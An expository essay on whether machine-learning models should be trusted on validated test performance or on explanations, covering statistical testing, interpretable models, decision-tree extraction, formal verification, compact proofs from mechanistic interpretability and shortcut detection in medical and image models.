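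London also points out that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they reasoned that removing more breast tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. McCoy and colleagues describe a similar case in which doctors gave heart attack patients drugs against irregular heartbeats to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased mortality. A false explanation can do more harm than none because it gives people a reason to stop checking, whether they are doctors like these or testers who stop after 16 tests because they believe that only four inputs matter.

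*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) applies this caution to learned models. According to the article, clinicians tend to interpret explanations as causal. They may then trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a sound model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The article proposes basing trust instead on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves decisions in practice.

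Lawyers have made a similar argument about regulation. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should make validation central when explaining a system is infeasible or too expensive. They define validation as ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, and they classify systems by validity and explainability. A deep network that performs reliably is "valid-opaque", and they would allow its use in medicine or finance with suitable safeguards. A readable model that has had little testing is "pre-valid explainable", which they consider unsuitable for high-stakes use. It could instead go into a regulatory sandbox, where developers try out a system under supervision. Scrutinizing the readable model more makes sense, because people who can follow every step of a decision tree still have to find out whether its predictions are correct.

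### Sampling from a defined domain

London's argument shows that people can do without mechanisms, but not how to test a network. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) give a procedure in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. Two are machine-learning researchers, and the third works for the certification company TÜV Austria. They were responding to the draft EU AI Act, which they thought required a great deal of documentation but no testable standard of quality.

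They accept much of what Stanovsky and colleagues believe about deep networks. Training is so sensitive to small changes that nobody can predict the resulting model, and a model that handles three or four inputs correctly may fail on one between them. They conclude that developers have to measure performance statistically, as researchers measure the efficacy of drugs.

They compare such a model to a knife that a manufacturer has "trained" on apples, broccoli and watermelons. The buyer finds that it can't cut one variety of apple, squashes bent cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. "Intended for vegetables" is too vague a description to test. A better question is how likely the knife is to fail on a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private, non-commercial kitchen in Europe. The answer could differ for a restaurant or for a private kitchen in China.

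The developer must first define the application domain precisely enough for someone else to draw random cases from it. For a medical imaging model, the definition could include the X-ray machine's specification, how staff position patients and the patients' ethnic groups. A risk analysis then sets minimum performance levels based on how often each kind of harm may be allowed to occur. Finally, testers draw independent random cases from the domain and check whether the model meets those levels.

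Nobody may use information about the test cases during development, even informally. For this reason, Nessler and colleagues reject a fixed test set for certification. Developers would eventually learn what was in it, and their models would improve on the test without improving in use. Stanovsky and colleagues likewise object that if developers keep modifying their models until one passes a benchmark, it may have passed by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Testers can largely avoid this problem by drawing fresh random samples after training has finished.

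Random sampling would also expose the talking toy. Suppose that one in ten of the harmless requests children make contains the word "help", as in "can you help me spell elephant?" A toy that refuses all of these has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100 randomly chosen harmless requests without a mistake. The regulator in the example missed the "help" rule because it wrote six questions by hand and they happened to share a word. A large enough random sample of real requests does indicate average behaviour, as long as children keep making the same kinds of requests, so Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no benchmark of any size can be known to indicate future behaviour.

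### Rare cases and new settings

An average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and does not contain "help". A sample of 2,995 random requests has only a 3% chance of including such a request. If the toys in use receive a total of a million requests a day, they will give about ten dangerous answers a day. Testers could use importance sampling to include more dangerous requests, as Nessler and colleagues allow when there is a sound mathematical argument for it. But testers first have to know which kinds of request to include, and drawing more requests will not add a kind they left out.

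Inference from tested to untested cases is also harder when users search for failures. A child who enjoys making the toy misbehave will rephrase a request until the toy complies, and so will an adult with worse intentions. Nessler and colleagues concede that testers cannot predict from random prompts how a chatbot will hold up against such a search. They think testers can certify its answers to typical opening prompts, but consider it nearly impossible to predict what a determined user could get out of it.

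When a system is used in a new setting, it can be unclear whether the new cases belong to the same population as the tested ones. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that London's comparison with drugs fails here. If a drug trial has included all the relevant groups of patients, researchers often expect the effect to carry over to ordinary practice (though philosophers dispute how far it does), but a learned model's performance may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not use many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

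A plausible reason for the difference is that doctors know lithium acts through the body's chemistry, even though they don't know exactly how it works. They can therefore be confident that the lighting in the ward and the make of the hospital's computers don't change its effect. This very limited theory of the drug is enough to rule out most differences between hospitals as irrelevant. Nobody can do the same in advance for an image classifier, which might respond to the lighting, the camera or the way a technician labels the scan.

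Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can address poor generalisation with better training data and openness about how they built the model. A clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity, which everyone knows to record, but less well for something like lighting, because people compare only the features they suspect matter. Blackman and Veerapen are right, though, that an explanation does not guarantee generalisation either, since a model can give a sensible-looking reason for a wrong answer.

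Random sampling has a similar limit. Within the domain, it accounts for factors nobody has listed. If a tenth of the clinics are badly lit, about a tenth of a random sample will be too. But someone still has to decide whether a new clinic belongs to the domain. Nessler and colleagues want the domain's definition to include every condition that could be relevant, and identifying those conditions requires some knowledge of what affects the model. If the assessors don't have that knowledge, they can test again at the new clinic. Retesting is often the better choice and needs no explanation, but its results are not inferred from the old tests.

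Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, offer a way to make such decisions less arbitrary. They argue that, over many studies, drug researchers establish a drug's average effect and also the doses, timings, patient types and other conditions under which it works, and the limits beyond which it stops being useful. A doctor can then compare a new patient with those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar record for a learned model, covering its data, hardware, intended users, performance measures and purpose. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which develops the same analogy, describes this process in medicine as a way to manage uncertainty.

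Evidence that an AI system is reliable in the set-up where it was tested may not show that it is reliable in a new context. For example, one trial randomly assigned 80,033 women in breast cancer screening to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The groups had similar cancer detection rates, and staff in the AI group had much less work. This is strong evidence about that system in that screening programme, and researchers didn't need to explain the system to obtain it. To judge whether the result applies to them, a clinic with different scanners or less experienced staff would have to consult the record of the conditions in which the system was tested. That record helps only if it includes the conditions that affect performance.

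An explanation can help identify those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, some of these symptoms become less common among infected people, and the model becomes less accurate. If staff know that the model relies on those symptoms, they can anticipate this decline instead of discovering it from the model's mistakes.

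The prediction in this example combines an explanation of the model, which shows staff that it relies on loss of smell, with medical research showing that newer variants cause this symptom less often. Knowing how a model works lets people predict its output, but they also need to know about the disease to judge whether that output will be correct. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* defends explanation methods, similarly describing them as ways to unpack the model's behaviour and not, in general, as sources of evidence about causes and effects in patients.

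Knowing about the hidden fault in the 20-input device would help in the same way if the device's operational profile changed. If a customer installed it where eight of the ten trigger conditions always hold, only two would be left to chance, and the device would fail in one case out of four. Someone who knew about the fault could predict the new failure rate without further testing.

### Concessions

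Stanovsky and colleagues would accept an imperfect theory. They acknowledge that approved drugs still cause side effects for unknown reasons, and that physicists have refined and superseded Newton's laws. Regulators use the best theory available and revise it after a failure, but Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no such theory exists for deep networks.

This concession brings them closer to London than their conclusion suggests. Lithium's approval did not depend on knowing how it steadies mood. Doctors had enough background knowledge to decide whom to include in a trial and which future patients were similar. If that is enough for drugs, a network might likewise require only a reliable account of which differences between cases affect it, not a full explanation of its billions of parameters. Stanovsky and colleagues' own example of failed regulation also gives some support to the other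 side, because the remedy was better testing. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, the FDA demanded more rigorous trials and proof of safety and efficacy.

Supporters of relying on validated performance concede that explanation has a role in extrapolation. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* agrees with London about justification, arguing that we judge a hammer by the work done with it and don't ask how it functions. But it also says that explanations help predict the conditions under which something will work, which a hospital needs to know when it considers adopting a model from elsewhere. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel add that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque when explaining them is affordable and useful. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque systems compelling when the systems make decisions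 autonomously, though their reasons concern fairness and rights more than extrapolation.

Those who want explanations concede at least as much. Grote writes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well, since more varied training data could also achieve this. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls it indisputable that explanation methods should not replace evidence of effectiveness, and considers the choice between thorough evaluation and explanation a false one. Stanovsky and colleagues don't propose replacing testing with explanation either. They consider current explanations inadequate, so they would require active human oversight of every high-risk use, however well the model performs on benchmarks.

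Changes to the model are the hardest case for a purely statistical approach, as its supporters also concede. Nessler and colleagues see no way to test in advance how a system that keeps optimising itself will behave, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave open how far such a system can be validated. For ordinary updates, only a new test can measure the true effect. Nessler and colleagues suggest that, under certain conditions, developers could do a small amount of controlled updating before a new assessment. But changing a few parameters can greatly alter the output for some inputs, so anyone who relies on this allowance needs a reason to believe that the update's effects will be small.

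## Which explanations can be proved correct?

Sixteen tests are enough to determine the behaviour of the 20-input device only if the other 16 inputs have no effect, which has to be established by means other than those tests. For learned models, a proof is sometimes possible. The simplest case is a model small enough for people to read, because the model is then its own explanation. When people can't read the model, a computer may still prove a narrower statement about it, for example that the values of certain inputs determine one output, or that the model is right on at least a given share of all possible inputs. Such proofs cover untested inputs, but they get much harder to obtain as models grow.

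### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about the person. The CORELS algorithm, trained on data from Florida, produced a one-sentence model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County.

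Anyone who reads the CORELS rule can tell what it predicts for every possible defendant without running the model. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record and no arrest for a 40-year-old man with three previous offences. A judge may well object to these predictions.

Part of Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations is purely logical. She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the surrogate agreed with the original on every input, nobody would need the original. So the two must differ on some inputs, and the explanation is wrong on those. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

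Matching a system's outputs doesn't prove an explanation correct either. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula containing race can imitate the scores even if COMPAS never uses race. Such a formula would lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

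Rudin's logical argument applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. It does not rule out true partial statements about opaque models. For example, "the output never depends on input 7" can be completely true of a model while leaving out nearly everything else about it, and it may be exactly what an assessor needs to know.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. She had not found any high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model.

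She concedes that deep learning has large advantages with images, and that good interpretable models can be hard to find. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest total of two things, the share of training cases it gets wrong and a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most lists without trying them, and solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

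This is a good reason to try a readable model first when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts. Rudin would expect a readable model to match the extubation network, which uses 25 clinical readings. The argument is much weaker for photographs and free text, where no known readable model performs as well as the best networks.

### Copying a network into a tree

Developers who can't train a good readable model directly can train a network and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for controllers, which are models that choose one action after another, such as moving a paddle left or right in a video game. The paper's method, VIPER, trains a tree on the network's games and then lets the tree play. For every situation the tree encounters, VIPER records what the network would have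 done, adds this to the training data and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The tree has to play for itself because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences. This weighting keeps the trees small. For a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (branching points and endpoints), while an earlier method without it needed 7,967.

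The most instructive result came from a toy version of Pong, in which the player loses if the bouncing ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. Five numbers describe the game's state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. The network had a perfect average score over 50 games, and a tree of only 31 nodes also played perfectly. By the zero-failure bound, 50 games without a loss support only the claim that the loss rate is below about 6%.

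Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from each new position. Within each branch of the tree, the ball and paddle move according to linear formulas, so the claim can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, to check the conditions for a ball failing to return in time. If no values satisfy them, the tree can't lose.

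Z3 found that a ball that starts close to the side of the screen can make the paddle swing back and forth and miss. The perfect scores had not revealed this failure. Bastani and colleagues found that they could repair the system by adding one branch at the top of the tree with a safer action for this situation, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

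For this one property, in a game whose rules are completely known, the proof makes further testing of the tree unnecessary. However, the proof applies only to the tree, so a developer who submits it but sells the original network has shown nothing about the product. The network did not fail in the situation that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others.

The proof also has to be about the right property. In another task, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. A three-node tree did this perfectly, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a simplified version of the physics. In a version where the cart should stay in place, the network and the tree again had perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target position. The score had only rewarded keeping the pole up.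 To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to replace the network with a different teacher.

The tree can perform somewhat worse than the network it copies. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. That tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

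However, the tree's simple structure makes it easier for a solver to verify than a neural network, whether or not people can understand it. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a game state could change before the tree's action might change. This took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes to do the same for a network on four of these states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

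Some engineers use "verification" for a much weaker check with trees. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree to monitor a model that divides a mobile network's capacity between types of traffic. The tree predicts a user's type of traffic from measurements of the connection, and a mismatch suggests something may be wrong. Its predictions are correct 82% of the time with one version of the model and 91% with another. The tree is fast enough to run on a live network, where solvers would be too slow, but a match doesn't prove anything about other inputs.

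### Proving which inputs are enough

A formal explanation explains a single output without changing the network. For a model f and an input x, a set S of the values in x is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every possible input x′ that agrees with x on S. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient.

Suppose a model with three yes/no inputs computes f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. It stays 1 for any x₃ if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so {x₁, x₂} is sufficient. The set is also minimal, because fixing only x₁ allows (1, 0, 0), which gives 0, and fixing only x₂ allows (0, 1, 0), which also gives 0. It covers two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), although the tester has run only the first.

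Other explanations cover the remaining inputs. For the input (0, 0, 1), the value of x₃ is sufficient by itself, which covers four inputs. For (0, 1, 0), the values of x₁ and x₃ are sufficient, and for (1, 0, 0), those of x₂ and x₃. Four tests with four proved explanations therefore determine the output for all eight inputs. In larger models, proved explanations can replace more tests. With 20 yes/no inputs, a sufficient set of four values covers 65,536 cases.

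An input can have more than one minimal explanation. For (1, 1, 1), {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} are each sufficient. Someone shown only {x₃} might wrongly conclude that x₁ and x₂ never matter.

The proof also shows only that the output stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct answer does too. Suppose it is proved that one patient's values for three readings, including the degree of sedation, fix the extubation network's output at "continue ventilation", whatever the other 22 readings are. A clinician would still have to judge whether every patient with those three values should stay on the ventilator. If any of them should not, the clinician has found a fault. Otherwise, this one judgement covers an enormous number of untested patients.

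Computing a formal explanation requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output can't change while certain inputs vary. The basic algorithm, used in a method called VeriX, considers one input at a time. If the verifier proves that the output stays the same when this input varies together with all those already left out of the explanation, the algorithm leaves this input out too. Otherwise it keeps the input. In the three-input example, the algorithm keeps x₁ because varying it can change the output. It also keeps x₂, but leaves out x₃.

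With images, these methods usually let each free pixel vary only within a fixed distance of its original brightness. The guarantee then holds only for images close to the original, which is much weaker than a guarantee that holds for any values of the free pixels. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a version called an optimal robust explanation, which also minimises a chosen quantity, such as the number of inputs in the set.

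VeriX calls the verifier once per pixel, which means 784 calls for a picture of a handwritten digit. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free many pixels in a single call and halves the group if the attempt fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces a faster method, FaVeX, which stops halving groups once that no longer saves time and reuses partial results from the previous call. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the altered picture that came closest to changing the output in the last search. The table gives the average time per picture of a handwritten digit for all three strategies, run on the same verifier.

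| Units in the network | One pixel at a time (as in VeriX) | Halving groups (as in VeriX+) | FaVeX | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 183 seconds | 65 seconds | 21 seconds | 71 |
| 100 | 243 seconds | 146 seconds | 48 seconds | 83 |
| About 25,000 | 19 minutes | 17 minutes | 10 minutes | 255 |
| About 230,000 | 2.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 457 |

The figures for the largest network are averages over only three pictures. Free pixels could vary by a tenth to a quarter of the full brightness range, depending on the network.

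When a verifier runs out of time on a pixel, as often happens with the larger networks, the standard procedure keeps that pixel in the explanation. The explanation then mixes pixels that can change the output with pixels that the verifier couldn't decide. On the largest network, a standard explanation took about four hours and contained 452 pixels, all undecided. De Palma and colleagues therefore define a new kind of explanation that separates the two groups. The table's last two rows use this kind. Of the 457 pixels in the bottom row, 207 belonged to a change that the verifier found to alter the output, and 249 remained undecided.

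An explanation that includes 58% of the picture is hard to learn anything from, although De Palma and colleagues show an example in which the decided pixels suggest how one digit could turn into another. The 327 pixels outside the explanation can each take at least 64 shades, so a single proof covers more than 10⁵⁹⁰ pictures, which is too many for any test programme to run. But these pictures are all variations on one handwritten digit, and they make up a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible pictures.

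The order in which the algorithm considers the pixels also affects the result. For traffic-sign images and a network of 20 units, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the order used in VeriX and 352 with one of the orders tried by De Palma and colleagues. Both sets of pixels are proved sufficient for the same output. An assessor should therefore read such an explanation as one true statement about the model, not as a list of everything that influenced the output.

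### Proofs built on how a network works

A formal explanation covers only inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so they could run every one and get the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is infeasible for larger ones.

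Gross and colleagues then examined the parameters to find out how the networks do the task. Each network gives every number in the sequence a weight, which becomes about 3.4 times greater whenever the number increases by one. The largest number therefore dominates, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and the network copies it to the output.

This makes a shorter proof possible. The network combines the numbers as a weighted average, so a mixture of several numbers can't distort its output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values: the largest, the last (where the network produces its answer) and one other. For example, if the network is right on every such sequence made from 10, 30, 50 and 20, with 50 as the largest and 20 at the end, it must also be right on the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20. The number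 of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31% and takes about four million times less computation than brute force.

Still shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Because larger numbers get much more weight, these proofs can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst about what the network copies from it. The best of them needs a further 16 times less computation, approximately, but guarantees only 70.2%. Without mathematical refinements, the guarantee drops to 34.9%. Some proofs also assume that a number's weight depends only on its size, and bound the error this causes. They guarantee at most 67.5%, and some guarantee practically nothing.

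A wrong explanation can't lead to a false guarantee here, because the proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. A poor explanation leaves a lot out, so the guaranteed accuracy is low. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks whose weights really did depend almost entirely on size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations, however researchers obtained them. This is much better than judging explanations by whether they sound plausible.

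However, the compact proof is quite loose as evidence of accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% allows for about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, when the true number is about 13,000. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would give a much closer estimate. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain and doesn't depend on which sequences are sampled. Both methods need the operational profile, and Gross and colleagues assumed that all sequences are equally likely.

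Gross and colleagues identify small, patternless errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. Calculating the weights involves multiplying several matrices (tables of parameters), and a simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The limit on the total error then becomes orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice.

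Researchers have since extended the method to other small tasks. The first networks had no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard component whose units are difficult to interpret. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the MLP in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had established the connection between them only by running all 3,481 possible inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each unit in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the MLP adds these areas to approximate the whole area under the curve. With this explanation, they could put a useful limit on the error without running every input.

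Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to assess competing explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two research teams had explained differently how the networks did this, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found structure that both teams had overlooked, and their own explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained, even though the task has just 14,400 possible inputs.

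Other researchers try to prove that an explanation remains accurate when the input changes slightly. Mechanistic researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, and check it on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the circuit and the full network the same input and use a verifier to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a continuous range of inputs. In their experiments with image networks, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input. They prove that their own circuits stay close to the network throughout the chosen range.

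### Why these proofs are hard to extend

The most common type of unit in these networks outputs zero if its input is negative (the unit is "off") and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive (the unit is "on"). If we knew which units were off and which were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and proofs about linear formulas are easy. But the number of on-off combinations doubles with each added unit, so a network with 230,000 units has more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

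Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating limits on what each unit can do, and they consider the two states separately only when these limits don't give an answer. This often works, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but may not reach one. Because formal proof is resource-intensive, they recommend it only where safety or security is critical. A formal explanation of one picture can take hundreds of such proofs.

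The largest network above, with 230,000 units, was probably easier to verify than an ordinary network of the same size, because its developers had trained it specifically to withstand small changes to its input. Even so, the verifier left many pixels undecided.

Language models are much larger still. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that translate a language model's internal activity into a short list of features with readable labels. The labels are informative only if the translation is accurate. For single layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they proved limits on how inaccurate the translation could become when words are replaced with synonyms. Using these limits in training the autoencoders reduced the largest possible error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20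 strongest features could be proved to persist through these replacements.

Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. The proofs also have a gap, because verifiers can't yet follow the effect of the synonyms through the entire model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct the range of possible activity separately for each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that particular mechanisms persist when inputs vary within limits, for up to four layers on a synthetic transformer. It also demonstrates, on a model with 1,218 parameters, how to use such proofs to remove unneeded parts.

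People also have to be able to read an explanation, and making it as short as possible takes even more computation. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit of three components. Removing any one of them gives wrong outputs, but two of them cancel each other out, so removing both leaves a single component that gives the correct outputs. An algorithm that only tries removing one component at a time would therefore keep all three. To be sure of finding the shortest explanation, it also has to consider removing groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of components.

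Faster computers and better algorithms would help with these problems, but people would still have to specify what to prove. This is easy for a Pong controller, which must not lose, and for finding the largest of four numbers, which arithmetic defines. But nobody can write down in terms of pixels what makes a picture show a pedestrian. Many proofs about image networks therefore show only that the output doesn't change when the picture changes slightly. Such a proof doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but a network could pass while missing the same pedestrian in every version of the picture.

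A solver also can't check the requirement that the extubation network's predictions be "timely". Clinicians could state narrower requirements, for example that raising the oxygen setting while everything else stays the same must never move the output towards extubation. Rudin counts such rules, when built into a model from the start, as a mild form of interpretability. For a network with 25 inputs, a verifier might well be able to prove such a rule for every possible patient, but clinicians would first have to agree that it has no exceptions.

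## Can explanations find faults that test scores miss?

Verifiers can prove very little about large image networks, so people usually use post-hoc explanations to investigate what such a network relies on. These explanations carry no guarantee, but they can suggest where testers should look. The best evidence for this comes from shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the available data but fail elsewhere, like the word "help" in the regulator's questions for the talking toy.

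Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read the subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Asking more questions in the usual way would not have exposed this, because Hans could always see the questioner's face.

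Test scores miss shortcuts for the same reason. Developers usually gather one collection of data, train a model on most of it and test it on the rest. A pattern that runs through the collection appears in both parts, so a model that relies on it does well on the test. A larger test drawn from the same collection only measures the inflated score more precisely.

The effect can be large. Medical researchers often measure performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports on networks reading chest X-rays from two hospital systems. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined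 test set. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the same set, but 0.815 at a third hospital system. A network that can recognise the hospital can therefore get most of its score without examining the lungs.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the facts about the patient.

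The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This is dangerously wrong as a guide to who can safely go home, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

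The test records contained the same pattern, so the rule made a model look more accurate. Records from other hospitals might well have contained it too, if doctors there also gave asthma patients extra care. The models could correctly predict who would die under the care that patients had received, but the hospitals needed to know who would be safe without that care. This is a failure of validation, and a better score on the same kind of records would not have fixed it. A clinical trial could have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk.

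The explanation of a different model therefore exposed this fault first. The researchers inferred that the neural networks, trained on the same data, must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but they were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found, such as one that could arise if pregnant women had also received extra care. They decided to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

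Caruana and colleagues later trained new models on 9,847 patients from one of the datasets and tested them on 4,352. Their preferred model adds up a score for each of 46 facts about the patient and for ten pairs of facts, and each score has its own graph. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would want to investigate before changing the model.

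A tester could have looked for the asthma fault in the neural networks without any explanation by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. With so few facts per patient, it would be practical to test every fact this way. The readable rule was useful because it gave people a reason to ask about asthma, and because they could see at once that a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma was medically absurd.

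### A tag in the horse pictures

Pictures have far more inputs to check, and a single pixel has no medical or everyday meaning. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older design, called a Fisher vector classifier, on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. Their scores for recognising horses were almost the same, at 81.60 and 80.45 out of 100.

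The researchers explained individual answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards through the model, dividing the score at each step among the values that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output score, and a heatmap displays them.

The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing.

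The heatmap only suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the idea. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Here too, behavioural tests confirmed a fault that an explanation had first suggested.

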